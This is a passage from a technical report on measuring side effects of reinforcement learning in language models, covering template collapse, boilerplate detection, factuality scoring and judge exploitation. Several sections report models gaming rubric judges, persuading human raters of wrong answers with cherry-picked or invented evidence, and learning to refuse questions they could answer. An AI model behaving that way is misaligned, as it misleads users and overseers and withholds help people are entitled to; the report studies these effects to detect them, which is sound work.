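The limit also means that a trace can score well if it contains a single detail from its prompt. In Countdown, one of the tasks in these experiments, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. If every trace copies out its target and numbers in the first line and then continues with the same boilerplate, the copied numbers will usually identify the prompt. Both measures will be near their maximum even though nothing after the first line depends on the puzzle. Scoring only the text after the first line, and leaving that line out of the context, would fix this.

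### The reward-variance explanation

According to Wang and colleagues, template collapse begins when the answers to a prompt all earn about the same reward. Their advantages are then close to zero, so the rewards contribute little to the update. Other parts of the training objective, the KL penalty and sometimes a bonus for entropy, push on every prompt regardless. For a prompt $x$, the size of the reward's contribution $g_{\text{task}}$ has an upper limit:

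$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the variance of the reward among answers to prompt $x$, and $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution grew with the variance, while the contribution of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat.

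The entropy bonus is a plausible cause. By the identity above, the change in mutual information is the change in $H(Z)$ minus the change in $H(Z \mid X)$. If the bonus raises variety within prompts, $H(Z \mid X)$, by 0.5 and total variety, $H(Z)$, by only 0.2, mutual information falls by 0.3. The KL penalty is a less plausible cause. It pulls the policy towards the starting model, whose reasoning presumably depended on the prompt, and an appendix to the same paper proves that a policy close enough to the starting model keeps nearly the same mutual information.

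GRPO complicates the account because it standardises rewards, which can turn tiny differences, such as a small length bonus, into large advantages. The update is then strong, even though the difference behind it may be meaningless. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, each move deducts 0.1 points, so two failed attempts can differ in reward only because one made fewer moves.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment that controlled reward variance directly. Wang and colleagues trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts as ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the mutual-information measure (apparently retrieval accuracy) fell from 0.95 to 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, and success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The quarters differ in more than variance, since low-variance prompts are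 often ones the policy always fails or always solves. If 0.73 is a retrieval accuracy, it is far above chance, so even the agent trained on the lowest-variance quarter had lost only part of its dependence on the prompt.

The proposed remedy is to skip prompts with low reward variance. At each step, the training program ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the update uses only the first three, which supply 11 of the total of 12.

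With PPO on Qwen2.5-3B, this filter raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game on slippery ice. It made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where success was already above 92%. Average success rose in all eleven combinations of model, algorithm and input type tested, though results on individual tasks fell in eight of 40 cases, by at most 3 points. The filter helps least when prompts have similar variance, because it then discards them roughly at random.

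### How well mutual information predicts success

In runs without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell early while entropy jumped, and success declined only later, so Wang and colleagues recommend retrieval accuracy as an early warning. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter strengths, the best variant of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, and the researchers conclude that entropy is a misleading indicator of success.

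These correlations are modest. A rank correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranks, and it is biased upward because it is the highest of several variants. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.14 from zero takes roughly 200 independent runs, so it is safer to say that entropy predicted almost nothing. Stronger filtering raised both mutual information and success, so mutual information might predict success less well among runs that all use the same filter.

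A comparison of ways to select prompts on Sokoban includes striking exceptions. The retrieval accuracy and entropy are those at the step where success peaked:

| Prompts kept at each step | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Those with 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| The half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 |
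| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Selected by response length instead | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy and the highest entropy, the pattern that should indicate template collapse, while the least successful run had the highest retrieval accuracy. Reasoning that depends on the prompt can still be wrong. An agent may also choose sensible actions after boilerplate reasoning, which the measure misses because it covers only the reasoning. A fall in retrieval accuracy is a good reason to read some traces from different prompts side by side, but it isn't enough to reject a checkpoint.

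Format compliance and reasoning length are easier to compute than mutual information, but they were poor substitutes for it. Some runs followed the required output format almost perfectly while their mutual information was low. Wang and colleagues take shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but reasoning became shorter in all eight runs they plotted, including one that used the filter meant to prevent collapse, so shortening is not specific to collapse.

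### Shared openings and closings

Other checks need only the text of the answers. The simplest is to count how often answers to different prompts begin or end the same way:

1. Take one answer per prompt, so that mode collapse doesn't inflate the count.
2. Replace names and numbers with placeholders.
3. Record the first eight words and the last sentence of each answer.
4. Find the share of answers that use each of the most common openings and closings, and compare it with the starting model's.

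If the most common opening accounts for 3% of answers before RL and 40% after it, the policy has acquired a habit.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that such habits differ greatly between models. They compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts using 25 measures. The average distance between the openings of two answers to the same prompt was 0.068 when both came from one model and 0.324 when they came from different models. It was only slightly higher, at 0.357, for answers paired at random across prompts and models. Only closings separated the models more strongly than openings did. These distances don't show how often a model reuses an opening across prompts, but they suggest that openings and closings are habits learned in training. In the two training pipelines the researchers followed, model-specific conventions appeared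 during supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reshaped some of them, so the right baseline is again the model immediately before RL.

Stock passages can earn a lot of reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways to prepare a model for RL with rubrics on science questions. One is supervised fine-tuning on answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric, and the other is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher guides the model on the model's own outputs. The researchers searched the answers for phrases that referred to the rubric or described the answer itself as correct, well structured or long enough. After 600 steps of RL, the search flagged 75.2% of answers from the run that began with supervised fine-tuning and 1.7% from the run that began with distillation.

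They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The first run's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, a loss of about 0.57 per flagged answer. The second run's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could hardly have fallen further with 1.7% of its answers regraded, so it doesn't show whether the new instruction also made the judge harsher on honest answers. Still, the first run's drop is strong evidence that much of its reward came from the stock claims, which a search for phrases was enough to find.

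Searching for specific phrases finds only those that someone thought to include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the checker, so self-praise is a more obvious candidate than disclaimers. Shan and Shao describe a medical rubric in which 8.4% of the weight went to safety items, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A stock closing sentence can satisfy such an item without considering the particular risk. Counting which openings and closings have become more common doesn't require guessing the phrases, but it misses templates in the middle of an answer and those that the policy rewords each time.

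*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make stock phrases less rewarding by scoring each prompt's answers on a random selection of the criteria in that prompt's rubric, which makes the reward from any one phrase less reliable. But if all the criteria have equal weight, the average share satisfied is the same on a random half of the rubric as on the whole, so a phrase that satisfies one criterion still adds the same reward on average.

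### Part-of-speech templates

Rewording often leaves the grammar unchanged. In the report's earlier example of template collapse, one opening contained "identify the key factors, weigh" and the other "list the main factors, compare". These phrases share no three-word sequence, but both consist of a verb, an article, an adjective, a plural noun, a comma and another verb.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, search for such patterns. A program labels every word and punctuation mark with its part of speech, then finds the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, between four and eight labels. Each of these is a template. The researchers report three statistics:

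- The *template rate* is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- *Templates per token* is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words.
- The *compression ratio of the tags* applies gzip to the sequence of labels instead of the words.

The comparison used 500 summaries per source, and its models are now old. In summaries of film reviews, 46.4% of the human texts contained a six-label template, compared with 89–100% of the models' texts. Most of that gap could be due to length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a template. OLMo-7B used a template in 97.0% of its summaries, but its 0.041 templates per token were almost the same as the human writers' 0.040. The difference is more convincing on news, with 0.024–0.042 templates per token for the models and 0.013 for people. Of the full news articles, also written by people, 98.4%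 contained a template, so the percentage of texts with a template is not very informative on its own when lengths differ.

The compression ratio of the tags is less sensitive to length than the ordinary compression ratio. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut news articles to their first three sentences, the tags' ratio fell by less than 1%, far less than the ordinary ratio did. Of the scores compared in that paper, it also showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

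Models can learn templates in pre-training, so a high rate of them is not evidence of reward hacking. Shaib and colleagues found about three quarters of OLMo's templates among the common patterns in its pre-training data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences, and the model had learned them early in pre-training. Only an increase over the starting model can suggest that RL is the cause. Taking the list of templates from the RL checkpoint's outputs alone would bias this comparison, because those outputs will contain more of them. One way to avoid this is to extract the list from both models' answers to half the prompts, then count matches in their answers to the other half.

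The template rate of the film summaries stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across a range of temperatures and similar sampling settings, so a rise during RL is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. However, many frequent patterns are just ordinary English phrases, and the least common of the 100 film templates appeared only four times. Labelling errors are likely in code, mathematics and mixed-language text, and Shaib and colleagues tested only English. The method can also miss a policy that follows the same outline every time, such as a definition, three considerations and a caveat, if the grammar of its sentences varies.

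### Guessing the prompt from the answer

A rough, text-only version of the retrieval test uses an embedding model. It embeds $P$ prompts and one answer to each, finds the prompt closest to each answer, and counts how often that prompt is the one the answer was written for. Chance accuracy is again $1/P$.

The choice of prompts largely determines whether this works. In Qiu and colleagues' data, different models' answers to one prompt had an average embedding distance of 0.176, compared with 0.895 for randomly paired answers. If the prompts cover unrelated topics, nearly any on-topic answer will match its prompt, even a template with the topic inserted ("To choose the right chess move, first consider the key factors that affect chess moves"). A harder test uses prompts on one topic that need different answers, such as 20 questions about dripping taps with 20 different faults. A policy that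 tells everyone to check the washer would score about 5%. As with the likelihood test, sentences that only restate the question should be removed first.

Embeddings also carry little information about layout. Eight people rated how similar pairs of answers were in form, and their ratings correlated at 0.59 with a measure of whether the answers used lists in the same way. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with that measure, and at about zero with the use of headings. If RL teaches a policy to put every answer into three headed sections with bullet points, the embedding test probably won't detect it, but counting headings and list items will.

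### When a fixed format is harmless

Many tasks call for a template. Of the human-written medical reviews that Shaib and colleagues measured, 83.3% contained a six-label template, because such reviews follow a set form. The rate for OLMo's reviews was lower, at 74.0%, but this doesn't mean they were better. Prompts may also request a list, a table or a fixed closing line. Qiu and colleagues removed such requests from their prompts before comparing models, and the same precaution makes sense here. Where the format is part of the task, evaluators can instead delete the fixed parts of the answers and test the rest.

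One way to test a passage that nobody requested is to swap it between answers to two different prompts. If readers don't notice the change, the passage doesn't depend on the prompt, though it may still be useful, as a standard warning about mixing cleaning products would be. Deleting the passage and rescoring the answers with the training reward shows whether the reward encouraged it. If the score barely changes, the passage is probably a harmless habit. If the score drops sharply and readers don't miss the passage, training was rewarding the policy for boilerplate.

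## Factuality and truthfulness

Statistics of length, vocabulary and diversity do not measure whether an answer is true, because none of them involves checking the answer against the facts. Boilerplate is often true, for example, and an answer can be false even if it is specific, varied and well worded.

*Factuality* is the extent to which the claims in an answer are true, while *truthfulness* depends on whether the information available to the model supports them. If a model makes up a name for the engineer of a village bridge and the name happens to be correct, its answer is factual but not truthful. Repeating a wrong name that appeared consistently in its training data would be truthful but not factual. Checking factuality requires a source of correct answers, and checking truthfulness also requires some evidence of what information the model had.

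### Short questions with known answers

The easier check uses short factual questions with an answer key and sorts the answers into right, wrong and declined. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the starting model gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40. After RL, it gets 45 right and 55 wrong and declines none. Judged by accuracy alone, the model has improved by five points, but its wrong answers have nearly tripled, and the share of attempted questions it gets right has fallen from 67% to 45%.

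A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages this change, because a guess might be right, while "I don't know" always scores 0. If declining scores $d$ instead, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is greater than $d$. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) sets $d$ to 0.5. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0.1, which still favours guessing in many cases when the answer is probably wrong.

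Grading by answer key also produces errors. On one of the three datasets that Yue and Vance used, the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit counted as right, and on the other two it rejected 4–13%. It therefore makes sense to read some of the rejected answers before concluding that a model has become less accurate.

The three shares don't show whether a model declined the right questions, but repeated samples from the starting model can help. Yue and Vance drew 32 answers to each question. If nearly all 32 are correct but the checkpoint responds "I don't know", it is probably declining a question it could answer. If the 32 answers disagree and the checkpoint gives one of them without hedging, it is probably guessing. The samples should come from the starting model because, after mode collapse, a checkpoint's samples agree even on questions it can't answer reliably.

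Agreement among a model's sampled answers is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 50% accuracy only where 29 of the 32 samples agreed. For the other combinations of model and dataset, between 8 and 23 were enough. Choosing a threshold therefore requires some questions with known answers.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Longer answers are rarely all right or all wrong. In biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, as Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found. Their method, which most later ones follow, scores individual claims:

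1. A person or a language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, each containing one piece of information. "The Polish-born physicist won two Nobel Prizes" contains three.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. A person or a model decides whether the passages support each claim.
4. The answer's score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. This is its *precision*. The model's score is the average over all the answers in which it didn't decline.

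*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second is a serious limitation in practice, because a wrong dose in an answer about a medicine lowers the score no more than a wrong year of approval.

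An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of a search-based assistant's claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. The annotators had mislabeled three, and five were subjective statements.

They also found that claims near the end of an answer were significantly less accurate than those near the beginning. A checkpoint's precision can therefore fall because its answers are longer, even if it is as reliable as before on the facts it used to include. Comparing the first ten claims of each model's answers would help separate the effect of length from a loss of reliability.

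Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by saying less. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method from 2024, checks claims with Google Search and combines precision with a measure of recall. For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$,

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that readers are assumed to want. Here is an example in which RL makes answers four times as detailed:

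| | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| True claims | 9 | 32 |
| False claims | 1 | 8 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Recall at $K = 20$ | 0.45 | 1 |
| F1 at $K = 20$ | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Precision has fallen and a reader now sees eight false claims instead of one, but F1 has risen by almost half. The starting model has the higher F1 for any $K$ up to 10, and the tuned model does from 11 onwards. Scores for real models are just as sensitive to $K$. *HalluLens* (2025), a review and benchmark of false claims by language models, cites an F1 of 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. In the same comparison, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8) but an F1 of only 73.5 at $K = 64$.

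Reports should therefore give precision, the numbers of true and false claims per answer, and the share of prompts the model declined. They can also include F1 if $K$ was fixed before training. Min and colleagues similarly recommend reporting abstention and the number of claims. In their comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had about the same precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. Growth in the number of claims, which also occurs in medical models trained with rubrics, can't be judged good or bad without counting how many of the new claims are false.

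### Cost and errors of automatic verification

Factuality takes the most work to measure of the four kinds of proxy. Measuring length, lexical richness and semantic diversity requires only the text of the answers, but checking factuality requires a search and at least one language model call per claim. In 2023, Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check 26 to 41 claims. A developer who samples 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, with 30 claims per answer, would have to check 48,000 claims per checkpoint.

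Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give more recent timings for VeriScore, another claim-checking program. The original took about two minutes per answer, so 1,600 answers would take 53 hours. They reduced this to under five seconds per answer, or a little over two hours for all 1,600, by running the steps in parallel on a pool of servers with a 70-billion-parameter model. Measuring average factuality doesn't require several samples per prompt, so one answer to each of 100 prompts is often a better use of the budget. Checking those 100 answers takes about eight minutes at that speed.

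A cheaper source of evidence can also help. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with searches of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation was only 0.82 for unsupported claims, which matter most here. Even these correlations may overstate how well the two methods agree, because a long answer tends to have more claims of both kinds whichever source is used.

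Without a source, the result depends on the knowledge stored in the verifier. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims this way, it estimated the precision of InstructGPT's biographies at 82.1%, while human annotators had put it at 42.5%. With passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's estimate was 47.6%. Having a judge assess a whole answer at once takes less computation but is also unreliable on facts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama judge with expert annotators and found agreement on 77.6% of cases for factuality and 98.4% for safety.

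The best-known accuracy figure for automatic verification, Min and colleagues' error rate of under 2%, is easy to misread because it is the difference between the estimated and human scores for a whole model, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true. A verifier that wrongly rejects ten and wrongly accepts ten still estimates precision correctly. Another that makes only eight mistakes, all wrong acceptances, overestimates precision by eight points. ChatGPT resembled the second verifier. It judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

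This bias can hide a decline during RL. If a verifier accepts a share $a$ of true claims and a share $f$ of false ones, and the real precision is $p$, it will report

$$q = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.30$, a fall in precision from 90% to 80% is reported as a fall from 88.5% to 82%. If RL also makes the false claims more convincing and raises $f$ to 0.60, the reported precision after RL is 88% and the decline almost disappears. To guard against this, people can check a few hundred claims from both models and estimate $a$ and $f$ separately for each model. The verifier and its source should also stay the same for every checkpoint, because a change in the search results could look like a change in the policy.

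### More answers to unanswerable questions

Models that reason at length often make more false claims than similar models that don't. Chen and colleagues tested two pairs of models on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The share of false claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B. The training of the models in each pair differed in more than RL.

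Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect by testing four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters before and after RL. They trained the models with PPO on competition mathematics, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All the problems had answers, so this reply never earned any reward. After RL, none of the models declined more than 2% of problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by removing essential information. The models declined between 1% and 16% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Refusal rates fell in every model, in some cases by more than 80%.

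Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward, led the three larger models to decline 73–90% of unanswerable mathematics problems and 70–99% of unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model still declined only 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems. Accuracy on most answerable mathematics tests stayed the same or fell by a few points, but it fell further on a set of 40 competition problems.

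The result on factual questions is weaker than it looks because the test contained only unanswerable ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all mathematical, so they don't show whether the models had also begun to refuse ordinary factual questions.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture that included trivia and unanswerable problems, and reported right and wrong answers separately. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model had learned to decline questions but had not gained knowledge. On easier trivia, however, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. In MiMo-7B, which they also trained, wrong answers dropped sharply within the first 40 steps, while right answers became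 much more common only later. An early fall in the error rate may therefore mean only that a policy has learned to say "I don't know".

Whether a model admits that it doesn't know can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without this instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Evaluators should test with and without such an instruction, since users rarely include one.

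### Refusing questions the model can answer

RL can also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer correctly. Precision doesn't detect this, because a refusal contains no false claims. In one case Yue and Vance found, a judge's uncertainty about one kind of question led the trained model to refuse to answer it.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge model of similar size, with no answer key, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to decline. The researchers therefore tried stricter thresholds, including one that accepted only 35% of the starting model's answers. For one judge, this required a probability above 0.98. That judge rejected the correct answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic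 because it gave it a probability of 0.96.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it had known, although it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it hadn't forgotten them.

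To test whether the twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 31% of the unseen former capitals it knew when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. The grader was also strict on other questions, which may explain the 31%, but the additional refusals came from changing those twelve verdicts.

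The overall abstention rate did not reveal the problem. Models trained with the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally many random rejections, but the two groups differed in which questions they refused. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

Grouping refusals by kind of question would reveal the loss. Developers can also look for it before training by giving the judge the starting model's correct answers and checking which kinds it rejects most often. Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needed no judge or answer key. They sampled answers from the model before training, then rewarded it for giving the answer most samples agreed on, and for declining when the samples disagreed. This reward performed about as well as the answer key on average, and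 the models refused only 9–11% of the questions about former capitals. All these experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and short answers, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in long answers.

### Convincing people without being right

Human raters do not protect against reward hacking if RL makes wrong answers more convincing to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. People had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests.

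For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of such arguments and another with a reward based on general chat preferences. These are the percentages before and after RL:

| | Passage questions, task-specific reward | Passage questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
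| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. The last row uses only questions that both models got wrong, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions they failed. According to the raters' feedback, the tuned models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

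The programming result depends partly on how the researchers set the reward. They noticed that raters mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones, even if it worked only on simple inputs. But this rule imitated the raters reasonably well, since their verdicts correlated with it at 0.59 and with one another's at 0.63. The result also depends on the time limits, because raters with more time would have caught more errors, though raters in ordinary preference collection are often in a hurry too.

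Judges are vulnerable in a similar way. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models against a judge's verdicts on grade-school mathematics, in a setting that suppressed the models' reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict panel of three families still accepted 55% of them. The low accuracy makes this an extreme case, because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time could have a gap of at most 5 points.

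Yue and Vance's results seem to conflict with this. Their judges also rewarded some wrong answers, but the models mostly memorised those answers for the training questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. However, their models answered in a few words, which leaves little room for a persuasive argument. Habits of form did carry over. In all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also gave longer answers to new questions. The risk is probably greatest when answers include explanations, since a model can use the same persuasive style on any question.

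### When factuality is the reward

Models can also exploit a direct reward for factuality, since repeating a safe statement is an easy way to avoid errors. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, T5-Large, to explain its answers to yes-or-no questions. They used a method similar to RL, in which the reward was a larger model's probability that the explanation was factually correct. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat.

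When the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model gave incomplete explanations instead of repetitive ones. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and never mentioned Venus. The definition is true and doesn't repeat itself, so it satisfies both rewards without explaining the answer. Neither repetition nor incompleteness would lower a factuality score. Ramnath and colleagues give examples of these problems rather than rates, and they found repetition in a larger model as well, so the first reward may have strengthened an existing tendency to repeat.

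Newer models shorten their answers in less obvious ways. Wang and colleagues gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, with small penalties for bad formatting and for too little information. Under such a rule, brevity pays. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B's results on three benchmarks were as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

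| | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| General topics (LongFact) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, the model made half as many claims but more true ones, which is a real improvement. On general topics, it made six fewer true claims and two fewer false ones, and on supplied documents, its true claims fell by almost half. All three results would look good if judged by precision alone. The share of biographies with no false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but the 44% includes the roughly 30% of questions that the model refused, because an answer with no claims counted as correct.

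The researchers tried two ways to restore detail. One rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the starting model's, but it didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because they were more accurate. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. This made answers more detailed, but it rewarded false claims as much as true ones and produced the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

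Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting only supported claims. They also noticed a further problem, that a model can fill its answer with facts about something else. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of their model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and went on to give many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, they used a reward with three parts:

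$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The last term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, which should penalise irrelevant text. Across six benchmarks, precision rose by 23.1 percentage points on average and the number of supported claims rose by 23%, while a judge preferred the new answers to the old ones at least half the time. More detail therefore doesn't always cost accuracy. However, VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores. The researchers used the original program for the final evaluation and their faster version for training, but both check claims in the same way, so a bias in the method could inflate both.

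The weights also determine how many false claims an answer can contain and still earn a high reward. In the earlier example, the answer with 9 true claims out of 10 has a first term of 0.82 and a logarithm of 2.30, while the one with 32 out of 40 has 0.78 and 3.50. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.03 and the judge scores the two equally, the second answer earns a higher reward, even though it has eight false claims and the first has only one.

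*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages detail with a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training. The full reward also includes a general preference score and a length penalty. The penalty discourages padding, but it can also encourage a model to leave out facts, which works against the checklist. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning, performance improved on questions about supplied documents but fell on general topics. One possible reason is that the verifier treated tentative steps as false claims, even when the model later corrected them.

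## Comparing the proxies with independent judges

A claim checker can detect an increase in false claims, and a token count can detect longer answers, but neither can establish whether the answers are worse overall. That requires a judge that weighs each answer as a whole and did not supply the training reward. Two studies from 2026 trained models with rubrics, then used judges that had no role in training to compare the trained models with their starting models. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a known bias, but neither of these studies did, so their conclusions depend on how far the independent judges can be trusted.

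### False credit from a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a training judge marked each criterion as met or not met. They ran the training twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A *reference panel* of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Only the grader differs, so a gap between the two scores measures how far the training judge's grading departs from the panel's.

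The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

To see whether the policy was learning to collect such false credits, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and defined the *exploitation rate* as

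$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion on which the panel disagrees counts as valid, which keeps the estimate conservative.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medicine with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

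The exploitation rate can also rise without any exploitation. Suppose a judge decides 20 unmet criteria by coin toss at every checkpoint. Each has a one in four chance of going from rejected to credited, so about five will be newly credited each time. A criterion that the policy learns to meet is newly credited only once. When the policy stops improving, coin tosses therefore account for every newly credited criterion, and the rate goes to 100% although the policy has not changed. But coin tosses can't keep raising the training reward, so they don't explain why it kept rising under the weak judge after the panel's reward had levelled off. The rate should be read together with both reward curves.

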